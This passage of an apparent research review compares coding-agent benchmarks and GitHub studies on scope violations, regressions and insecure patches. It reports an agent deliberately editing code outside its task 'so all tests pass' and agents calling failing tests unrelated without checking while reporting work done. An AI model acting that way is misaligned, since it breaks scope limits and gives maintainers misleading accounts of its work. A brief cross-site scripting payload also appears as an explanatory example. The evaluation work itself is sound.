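Some blockers are ordinary hidden tests, or commands that check whether the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. Others limit the scope of a patch. A maintainer can list the files an agent may change, cap the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that an edit stays inside a particular function. If `billing.py` were off limits in the `read_report` task, the 140 reformatted lines would reduce the score to zero.

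The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. A test that passes there does not detect the bug, so it cannot show that the patch fixed it. In the `read_report` example, a test that requests `2026/march.txt` fails on the unfixed code, so it meets the criterion.

This check does not establish that a test requires the right behaviour. If the agent also wrote a test that requires an empty string for a missing report, that test would fail on the old code too and so meet the criterion, even though it enforces the change that caused the blank page. Catching the regression would take a separate test from the maintainer or a careful reading of the patch. The path traversal would also go unnoticed unless a criterion covered it.

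The grading relies on a language model to score the patch's quality against written instructions and to adapt the maintainer's tests to the agent's code so that a good solution does not fail merely because it uses a different function name. To find weaknesses in the criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

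### Scores from June to November 2026

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on all three task sets, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on the full 150 tasks. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.6, scored 16% on Main.

A revised version, 1.1, gives zero to any attempt in which an agent looked up the solution on the internet, but doesn't penalize legitimate internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By September the leading models were scoring around 50% on its Main set. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

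Version 2.0 came out on 27 October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects than version 1.1, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The new version also places more weight on what the company calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

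Cognition ran the same models on versions 1.1 and 2.0, each at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

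In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The scores of 13.4% in June and 49.1% in November don't form a trend, because the first comes from the 50 hardest tasks of the original version and the second from different tasks with different criteria. As the table shows, changing the version alone can move a model's score by more than 20 points. Comparisons within a version are safer, and they usually favor newer models. On version 1.1, for example, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.8 points.

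Higher scores don't show that passing patches have become cleaner. A patch that doesn't work and a patch that works but edits a forbidden file both score zero, so a model could gain several points by solving more tasks while leaving as much damage as before in the tasks it solves. Telling whether passing patches are cleaner would require the share of patches that pass every correctness test but fail a blocker on scope or quality.

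The same ambiguity affects the table's only comparison involving training. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, which raised the score by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The extra training evidently produced more patches that meet the maintainers' criteria, but the totals don't show whether the cause was better fixes or greater restraint.

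Cognition also has a conflict of interest, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and advertised SWE-2 by citing its FrontierCode score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower cost. Lu and colleagues said in June that they did not plan to release the tasks, so that models could not train on them, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI publishes version 1.1 results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, and it notes that different models run in different agent software. Cognition did publish version 2.0 even though its own model scored barely half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 there, which counts in its favour.

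Building version 2.0 also revealed flaws in code that people had written and merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project accepted, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found unhandled edge cases in the original pull requests. In one project, an agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in the accepted code. Human review also misses some hidden damage, so the fair comparison for an agent's code is code that people merge.

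### Agent code in real projects

Two studies of public GitHub projects allow that comparison, and their results are more favourable to the agents. Both use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests opened by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They examine the same 33,596 requests to projects with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark by a GitHub user), so they are not independent evidence. Like METR's study, they describe old agents, as the requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

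*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of the pull requests opened by five coding agents. Codex accounts for much of that figure because it opened 65% of the requests and had the highest merge rate. Projects merged 51% of the other four agents' requests.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) added 4,027 pull requests by humans from projects that also received agent requests, and followed merged changes for 90 days. The table combines the merge rates with his figures for size and *reverts*, which are later changes that undo earlier ones.

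| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Human authors | 52 | 76.4% | 11.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 25% more often than human changes. For the other three agents, the difference from the human rate could be due to chance.

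Kraishan also searched the added lines for *security smells*, patterns that often accompany a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. The search covered 8,933 requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to include passwords and other credentials (0.9% against 2.2%) and less likely to use commands that execute text as code. Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its requests, but its requests were also far larger, so each had more code that could contain a smell.

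The search for *maintainability smells* counted lines longer than 120 characters and markers of unfinished work such as "TODO". Codex added fewer of these than people did, Devin added slightly fewer, and the other three agents added about as many. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, with conditions and loops inside one another.

### Why field data can look better than benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas users probably give an agent work they expect it to manage. The type of work makes a large difference. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 79% of their changes to automatic checks, but 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. SWE-bench consists of requests to fix or extend a program's behaviour, and agents also do worse at this kind of work in real projects. Devin and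 Copilot had 43% and 42% of their bug fixes merged.

The choice of projects also matters. Only 9,750 of the agents' requests went to the 810 projects from which Kraishan drew the human requests. The revert rate for Codex is based on 17,756 merged changes, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects. The owners of those projects may revert changes less often or record reverts differently.

People also filter the code before anyone measures its later effects. Only merged changes can be reverted, so the revert rates leave out the 28.5% of agent pull requests that were never merged. Many of the merged ones had human help. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews where those reviews were recorded, and a reviewer who notices a missing check may get it added before the merge. METR's maintainers, by contrast, judged the agent's first and only attempt.

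This filter may also have distorted the comparison of security smells. Kraishan's counts imply that almost all the human requests whose code he had collected had been merged. About two in five of the Claude Code requests had not been merged. The Claude Code total may therefore include smells from code that maintainers rejected, while the human total covers hardly any rejected code.

Codex is harder to explain in this way, because only 5.4% of its requests have any review on record. Most of its merges apparently happened without a formal review. Developers may have inspected the code before opening the requests, which would have kept the bad attempts out of the data. Or the owners may have merged the code with little scrutiny, and the 82.6% merge rate would then reflect their habits more than the quality of the code.

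Merge rates are also a poor measure of quality because requests are often rejected without anyone finding fault with the code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected requests to find out why they had failed. In 38% of them, no person had meaningfully engaged with the request before it was closed, and another 23% duplicated work in another request. Automatic checks or tests had failed in 17%. Reviewers called the code incorrect or incomplete in only about 6%. Most of these rejections are therefore not evidence of hidden damage.

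Kraishan's software only searches the added lines for suspicious text. It does not run the program, or attack it as security benchmarks do. To detect path traversal, it looks for file names joined inside a command that opens a file. The `read_report` patch joins the path on one line and reads the file on another, so the search would probably miss it. The search would also miss the changed return value, which matches no suspicious pattern.

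Counting later repairs can also mislead. Kraishan measured *churn* as the number of later commits (saved sets of changes) to the file that a request changed most, per 100 lines in the original request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for human authors, mostly because Claude Code's median request was nearly ten times as long. Before the division by length, Claude Code's advantage was negligible. If a 495-line request and a 52-line request each led to two or three later commits, the formula would produce almost exactly the same difference as the one between the medians.

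The revert count depends on the wording of commit messages, so it misses bad code that a maintainer rewrites without saying so in the message. Also, 90 days is a short time for faults that appear only when somebody changes a related part of the program. If the owner of the web application moved the reports folder after four months and this broke `read_report`, the failure would not be counted.

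## How often agents break behaviour they were not asked to change

METR's maintainers could reject a patch for breaking other code, but they judged each patch separately, so their verdicts don't show how much an agent breaks as it keeps working on the same project. SWE-bench runs pass-to-pass tests, which catch many regressions, but *TDAD* (2026) points out that its leaderboards don't display the results.

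The most detailed count of regressions comes from BOBA-Bench, the benchmark that Cuadron and Gupta published in November 2026.

### Twenty requests on the same code

Cuadron and Gupta searched the histories of 140 open-source Python projects for changes that developers had made to the code and its tests together. Such a change became a request if the new tests failed before it and passed after it. A language model wrote the request from the developers' tests, without seeing their solution. Twenty consecutive requests form a *chain*, and the benchmark has 280 chains. Most of the projects are small, and the developers' solution to a typical request changed 73 lines.

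An agent works through a chain as follows:

1. The agent receives the first request and a copy of the project. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits.
2. A separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and for the project's existing behaviour. The agent doesn't learn the result.
3. A new conversation starts with the second request. The agent has the code it left behind but no memory of writing it.
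4. After the second submission, the program runs the hidden tests for both requests, and this continues up to the twentieth.

A submission that fails the tests for the current request is a *silent miss*, because the agent has reported the work as done. A submission causes a regression if a test that passed before it fails afterwards, and the same submission can also be a silent miss.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. An attempt completes the chain if the final code passes every hidden test.

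| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure along the way | Attempts with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
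| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, agents completed 51% of the chains, and 35% of attempts included at least one regression, whether or not the agent later repaired it.

The risk in any single request is much lower. In a chain with no failures so far, the next request had about a 3–6% chance of causing the first one, and that chance didn't fall as the chain went on. At 5% per request, the chance of getting through all twenty without a failure is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, close to the 39% of chains that on average had no failure at any point. A human programmer with the same error rate would do no better, but Cuadron and Gupta didn't give the chains to people, so we don't know the human error rate.

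### Why a single request has two success rates

The paper reports that agents completed 95% of single requests in a separate experiment where all the earlier code had passed its hidden tests. Inside the chains, they completed 66–84%, but this range counts old failures against later requests. If an agent misses request 5 and never repairs it, requests 6 to 20 all count as incomplete, even if its work on them is perfect. When the researchers stopped counting at the first broken test in each chain, the range rose to 77–89%.

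The 95% figure makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. To produce verified code, the researchers let each agent retry the earlier requests until they passed, and they left out the stretches that the agent never got right.

In the same experiment, each agent attempted the next request both on top of its own verified code and on top of the developers' code. Across eleven models, success on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on human code, and was 1 point lower on average. Verified agent code was therefore almost as good a base for the next request as human code, though the experiment did not measure how easy it is for a person to read. Other benchmarks, such as CodeThread, examine follow-on work separately.

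The models failed much more often when they built on unverified code. After a silent miss, three of them failed the next request's own tests 22–29% of the time. When the same models attempted those requests on the developers' correct code, they failed 6–14% of the time, so the difficulty of the requests explains only some of the failures. The difference was 19 points for Kimi K3, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 9 for Claude Fable 5, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

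### What breaks

About 2.5% of the models' first-attempt submissions caused a regression. In most of these cases (2.1% of submissions), every test for the new request passed. These submissions best fit the definition of collateral damage, because the agent did what the user asked but broke something else.

The first failure in a chain is the easiest to interpret because everything before it still worked. A language model classified the causes of these first failures, and regressions were the most common cause for every agent, at 37–55%. The test results alone give a similar overall share of 44%. In the other 56%, the agent failed to meet the new request but broke nothing. Regressions still rank first in the classification because it divides those other failures among several causes, such as unfinished work and wrong logic.

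Of the 731 first failures that included a regression, 85% broke a test for an earlier request to the agent, typically the one three requests before. An agent could run the original project's tests before submitting, because they were in the repository, but it couldn't see the tests for earlier requests. New requests also tend to involve recently written code. For both reasons, the 85% figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents take less care with their own code.

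These figures include a broken behaviour only if a hidden test checks it. The blank page in the `read_report` example would count only if a test had requested a missing report. Cuadron and Gupta therefore expect the true share of regressions to be higher. However, some of the recorded failures result from flaws in the benchmark. A second model re-examined the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it.

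### A regression step by step

One of the paper's examples comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. In Python, a *decorator* is a line starting with `@` that a programmer writes above a function to change how the program treats it. Request 8 asked for three decorators that turn functions into commands: `@app.command`, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`. Each had to work alone, so code like this had to create a command called `greet`:

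```python
@app.argument("name")
def greet(name):
    ...
```

The agent's work on request 8 passed. Request 9 required the three decorators to work together on one function, with `@app.argument` and `@app.option` supplying details and `@app.command` completing the registration. It didn't mention decorators used alone.

In its new conversation, the agent looked for existing behaviour to preserve. The project's history showed that the latest commit, the agent's own work on request 8, had added the decorators. The agent concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote `@app.argument` and `@app.option` so that they only stored information for `@app.command` to use later. Then it tested the combined form, ran the project's visible tests and submitted.

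The new test passed, but two of the 197 tests for earlier behaviour failed because code like the example above no longer created a command. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempts. Five passed the request, so the agent had enough information to get it right. The agent did think to check for existing behaviour, but it wrongly assumed that nobody relied on code so new. A single visible test from request 8 would have corrected that assumption.

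In the paper's other example, Claude Fable 5 knowingly went beyond its task. It was asked to give lkml, a library for a data-modelling language, a function for writing lists. The agent saw two existing tests fail, confirmed that they had also failed before it started, and noted that the function they tested was outside its assignment. It changed that function anyway "so all tests pass", which undid behaviour that two earlier requests had specified. The two visible tests were out of date because BOBA-Bench updates them only in its hidden copy. This habit could come from training that rewards passing tests, or from imitating programmers who tidy up whatever they find. Cuadron and Gupta chose both examples for clarity, so the examples may not be typical.

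### What the agents could not know

Agents in BOBA-Bench have less information than most programmers. They start each request with no memory of earlier ones, and they are told not to modify tests, which discourages them from adding tests to protect their own work.

The researchers measured part of this effect by leaving the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository. This raised success on the next request by 4–5 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5–7% of those requests had failed without the tests, so the tests prevented most of the failures. The tests also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on, so preventing regressions may account for only part of the gain.

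Agents also seem to do better when a whole chain of requests stays in one conversation. In earlier runs that worked this way, Claude Fable 5 passed every request in turn in 66% of chains, compared with 36% of its first attempts when each request started a new conversation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 44% and 33%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs followed different rules, for example on when a chain ended.

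Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes similar results from EvoCode-Bench, which gives agents requests in rounds. Regressions were the main type of failure, and agents that kept a written record of the requirements more than doubled their success rate. Those agents may also have been better in other ways.

*FeatureArc* keeps one conversation for the whole task and has a far lower regression rate, but its shorter tasks could explain most of the difference. Among runs in which every stage had passed its own new tests, only 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken. Its tasks average 3.6 stages instead of 20. If 2.5% of submissions caused a regression, as in BOBA-Bench, about 9% of tasks that short would contain one. Keeping one conversation may still have helped, because a typical *FeatureArc* stage is several times larger than a BOBA-Bench request and so might be expected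 to break more.

### Whether agents could have caught the damage

Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was weak evidence of success. Running the project's whole test suite made no clear difference. In a sample from five models, agents had run the whole suite before 85% of the silent misses and 80% of the successful submissions.

Sometimes the agent saw a relevant test fail and submitted anyway. In at least 14% of the sampled misses, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden run, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. *FeatureArc* reports that in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. The agent had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages.

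Having a second agent review the code is not a dependable check either. In the review experiment where agents barely beat guessing, Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both implementations correctly in 19% of pairs. The task may be harder than it sounds, because some of the wrong code broke behaviour that an earlier request had asked for, and a reviewer can't recognise that without knowing what that request was.

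In another run, whenever a request left a test failing, the agent got one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation with the same request and a message that verification had failed. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model, but the share of attempts with a regression also rose, from 35% to 41%. That share rose for every model, although for six of the ten the increase could be due to chance.

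Cuadron and Gupta attribute the extra regressions to the lost conversation, because without it an agent has to rediscover what the code is for before it can repair it. Their results from false alarms, in which they told the agent that working code had failed, support this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempted repair broke something about 7% of the time in a new conversation and 2% of the time in a continuing one, though each figure comes from only about 150 false alarms.

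More specific feedback worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% when told only that verification had failed. Four rounds of the less specific message raised the repair rate to 28.8%, still below the result of naming the tests once. Part of the problem is therefore that agents don't know where to look.

### Stronger models and human programmers

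The share of attempts with a regression fell across three Claude Opus models, from 42.4% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 28.1% for Opus 5 in July and 22.9% for Opus 5.5 in September. This is evidence against the idea that training on tests steadily makes models more careless, although growing ability could have hidden such an effect. Regressions didn't fall faster than other errors, since their share of first failures was 39% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for Opus 5.5. The models may also differ in size, training data and reward, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these reduced the damage.

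*SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term maintenance, also found that models struggle to control regressions. *AI Analysis*, from Engineer's Codex, describes the benchmark's 100 tasks, each of which follows a real project through an average of 71 commits over 233 days. Most models caused regressions in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half, and newer models consistently did better than older ones from the same developer.

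The software a model runs in can affect regressions as much as the choice of model. On a subset of 58 BOBA-Bench chains, GLM-5.3-Flash caused regressions in 15 chains when it ran in the benchmark's usual agent software and in 36 when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent program. The counts for the three other models in this comparison differed much less between the two programs.

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched Python pull requests in the AIDev dataset for *breaking changes*, such as removing a function or altering its parameters, which can stop other code from working. Overall, 3.45% of agents' file changes contained at least one breaking change, compared with 7.40% of people's. But agents did worse than people in routine chores (9.35% against 4.95%) and in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does (6.72%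 against 4.36%).

These figures include changes that a project's maintainers wanted, because the search can't distinguish planned removals from accidental ones. The search also examines only the structure of the code, so it would probably miss a function that starts returning an empty string instead of `None`. Like the other AIDev studies, this one covers agents from 2025 or earlier.

### Could the reward have caused the poor checking?

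BOBA-Bench shows that agents often don't know about their mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta varied the code that a request applied to, the agent's memory and the feedback it received. They didn't vary any model's training, so their results can't show why the agents check their work so poorly.

The reward is a plausible cause, because careful checking earns nothing extra when the patch would have passed anyway. Training tasks also typically end when the agent submits its patch, so a test protecting `@app.argument` would matter only for a later request that never comes. But if the reward includes pass-to-pass tests, an agent that breaks tested behaviour gets no credit, so we would expect agents to protect tested behaviour and neglect the rest. Most of the regressions in BOBA-Bench did break behaviour for which the agent had no visible tests, but we would see the same pattern if the agents were careful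 and could only check what the visible tests covered.

Training can weaken a model's ability to recognise bad code. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), small models trained with automatically checkable rewards had to judge whether programs contained bugs. One 3-billion-parameter coding model recognised 66% of the buggy programs before training. This ability collapsed in three of its training runs but survived in others.

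A different reward can also improve checking. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found that an agent changed few of its patches when it was repeatedly asked to verify its work. Two stages of training, one of which rewarded the agent for writing tests that detect wrong repairs, then raised the share of issues it solved on the first try from 31.9% to 43.0%. This was measured on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues that the agent hadn't trained on. The result suggests that poor checking results at least partly from training. However, the 43.0% counts solved issues, and an agent that solves more of them could still break as many features that no test covers.

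## Security vulnerabilities in working code

Users usually notice when a patch breaks an existing feature, but a vulnerability can stay in a program for years because the program still works for anyone who uses it as intended. The web application in the `read_report` example shows the right reports for ordinary requests and also shows its settings file to anyone who requests `../settings.ini`.

Functional tests, which check that a feature works, mostly use inputs that ordinary users would enter, but an attacker looks for inputs that the test's author didn't think of.

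### A link that steals a login

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from features that programmers had once written insecurely. One of its tasks comes from Wagtail, a program for running websites. Wagtail converts the pages that editors write in their browser into HTML, the language of web pages.

The task asks the agent to write `link_entity`, the function that converts links. Some links lead to another page of the same site, which Wagtail identifies by a number. Others lead to an outside address. The function has to handle both and keep the link's text, and the request doesn't mention security. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 submitted code that works like this simplified version:

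```python
def link_entity(props):
    link = {}
    if props.get("id") is not None:
        link["linktype"] = "page"
        link["id"] = props["id"]
    else:
        link["href"] = props["url"]
    return DOM.create_element("a", link, props["children"])
```

The `href` value tells the browser where the link leads. With an ordinary address the link works, and the patch passes the functional tests. But if the address starts with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest of it as a program. Somebody with an editor's account could therefore save a link with this address, where `send_to_attacker` stands for a short piece of code:

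```text
javascript:send_to_attacker(document.cookie)
```

When an administrator clicks the link, the browser runs the code with the administrator's rights, an attack called cross-site scripting. The attacker may receive the cookie that keeps the administrator logged in, and can use it to take over the account. Wagtail's developers prevent this with one extra call, `check_url(props["url"])`, which accepts only addresses that start with a known safe prefix. The functional tests pass with or without that call.

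Some vulnerabilities don't change the program's output. In a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords. Some accounts have no usable password, and the secure version runs a dummy check on them so that rejecting a login takes as long as usual. The agent's version rejected these logins immediately. The result was correct, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist.

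### How the benchmark selects its tasks

Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 records of vulnerabilities that open-source developers had fixed over the previous ten years. For each suitable Python project, they went back to the version just before the fix. One agent deleted the code for the vulnerable feature, and another wrote a request for the feature based on the deleted code. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests developers had added with the fix became the security tests. On average, a task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

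The researchers kept a task only if the original human code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both. Five software engineers then checked for security tests that would reject a secure solution just because it differed from the developers' fix, and rewrote those tests where they could. That left 186 tasks from 100 projects.

Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate among the 12 combinations of model and agent software. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working patches were insecure. No combination produced working and secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

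These rates come only from features in which a programmer had once introduced a vulnerability that the project's functional tests missed. The benchmark excludes features that people usually write securely and features whose ordinary tests would expose the flaw, so the rates don't measure how often agents write vulnerable code in general. Suppose that 2% of a project's features are of the kind the benchmark includes, and that an agent writes a vulnerability into 80% of those. Then 1.6% of all the features it writes will have this kind of vulnerability.

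The original programmers passed every functional test and failed the security tests on all 186 tasks because the researchers discarded tasks with any other result. An agent's score of 11.8% therefore doesn't show that it is more careful than a typical programmer. Testing that would require giving the same requests to programmers who don't know about the vulnerabilities, and the study had no such group.

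The rates also depend on what the security tests cover. The tests check only for the vulnerability that the developers fixed, so a patch that avoids it but introduces a different one counts as secure.

### Telling the agent what to avoid

All of these runs included a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints on SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one run, the agent received a list of every type of weakness in the benchmark and had to pick the relevant ones before it wrote any code. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type was relevant, which for the Wagtail link would be cross-site scripting.

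| Hint | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The number of secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 or 28 out of 186. This gain of about 3 percentage points could be due to chance. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) repeated runs on 20 SusVibes tasks ten times and recommends allowing for an error of 2 to 3 percentage points in any score on the benchmark.

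When the agent had to pick the weaknesses, some insecure patches became secure but some secure patches stopped working, which the totals don't show. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an agent concentrating on security may neglect the requested feature. The agent also predicted the weaknesses poorly, picking about seven types per task, although most tasks have only one, and still missing at least a third of the right ones.

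About 73% of the working patches were still insecure even when the researchers named the weakness to avoid, so not knowing which danger to expect was only part of the problem. The name of a weakness is quite general. An agent told to prevent cross-site scripting must also recognise that a link's address can contain a program, and then find or write a function like `check_url()`.

### Newer models on the same tasks

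Since Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, has run newer models on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. It excludes 21 of them from its scores because their security tests require details that a secure solution doesn't need, such as the exact wording of an error message. As in the original study, the agents are told to follow security best practices but not that a vulnerability is involved.

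The next table combines results up to May 2026 from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with results reported in September in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

| Model | Agent software | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
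| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |

From Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the models became far better at building the features, but the share of their working patches that were secure didn't change. That share then tripled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The OpenAI models started with a higher share and improved less steadily. Even the best models in the table left the vulnerability in more than half of their working patches.

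Haynes notes that the secure shares of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within 1.4 points of each other, even though the models come from different developers, and suggests that the limit comes from the problem rather than from one model. But the close agreement could be a coincidence, because each share is based on about 150 patches and chance alone could shift it by several points.

Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the fixes are public and newer models may have seen them in training. Endor Labs counts a patch as a failure if it finds that the agent took the known fix from the project's history, the web or its training data. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports 38 such cases for Opus 5 and 17 for Fable 5.1. The published rates imply that 33 of the 38 Opus 5 patches worked and that 25 of those were secure. Copied solutions are therefore much more likely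 to be secure than the model's own work, so any copying that Endor Labs failed to detect would inflate the secure share.

Memorization is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's gains. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports no confirmed copying by GPT-6 Astra and one case by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran in the same agent software, and GPT-6 Astra's share of secure solutions was nearly 12 percentage points higher.

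The agent software also affects how often working code is secure. According to Endor Labs, Claude Opus 4.8 produced working and secure code for 20.7% of the tasks in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code, although it produced working code about equally often in both.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, but when Compagna repeated four of the original study's runs there, the rates of working and secure code were within about three points of the published ones.

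Teams that use these agents cannot tell secure patches from insecure ones by running the tests. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 would cost about $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent. The estimate assumes that half an hour is enough to find the flaw, but a project's own developers had once missed every one of these flaws.

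### Vulnerabilities in C and C++

SusVibes covers only Python. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 tasks in C and C++, languages prone to memory errors. The vulnerabilities come from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that cause failures.

SusVibes reconstructs each feature from the version of the code just before the vulnerability was fixed, which may be years after the feature was written. Chen and colleagues instead traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it, so the agent works in the same situation as the programmer who made the mistake. They tested five agents and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

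An agent's mistake is easier to compare with a programmer's when both start from the same code. But each task is still in the benchmark because a programmer got it wrong, so the selection again makes the human success rate zero. The 23.8% also combines the ability to write working code with the ability to avoid vulnerabilities, and an agent could miss the other 76.2% by failing at either one.

### Failed repairs and new holes

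Agents can also leave vulnerabilities when the task is to make code secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs on 150 Python tasks. In some tasks the agents were given insecure code and had to write a secure version, and in others they had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. All seven programs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

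The researchers collected 1,030 usable attempts. They searched the patches that passed the functional checks for insecure patterns, such as a user's input reaching a command that can execute it, and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 170 *silent failures*, meaning patches that seemed to work but still had a vulnerability:

| Type | What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
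| Omission | Left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction | Added a new vulnerability | 52 | 30.6% |
| Inadequacy | Added an incomplete protection | 36 | 21.2% |

In one task, a program inserted text from outside into an operating system command. An attacker could add a second command to the text, and the computer would run that too. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still inserted the text into the command in the same way. The tests passed because they supplied only harmless text.

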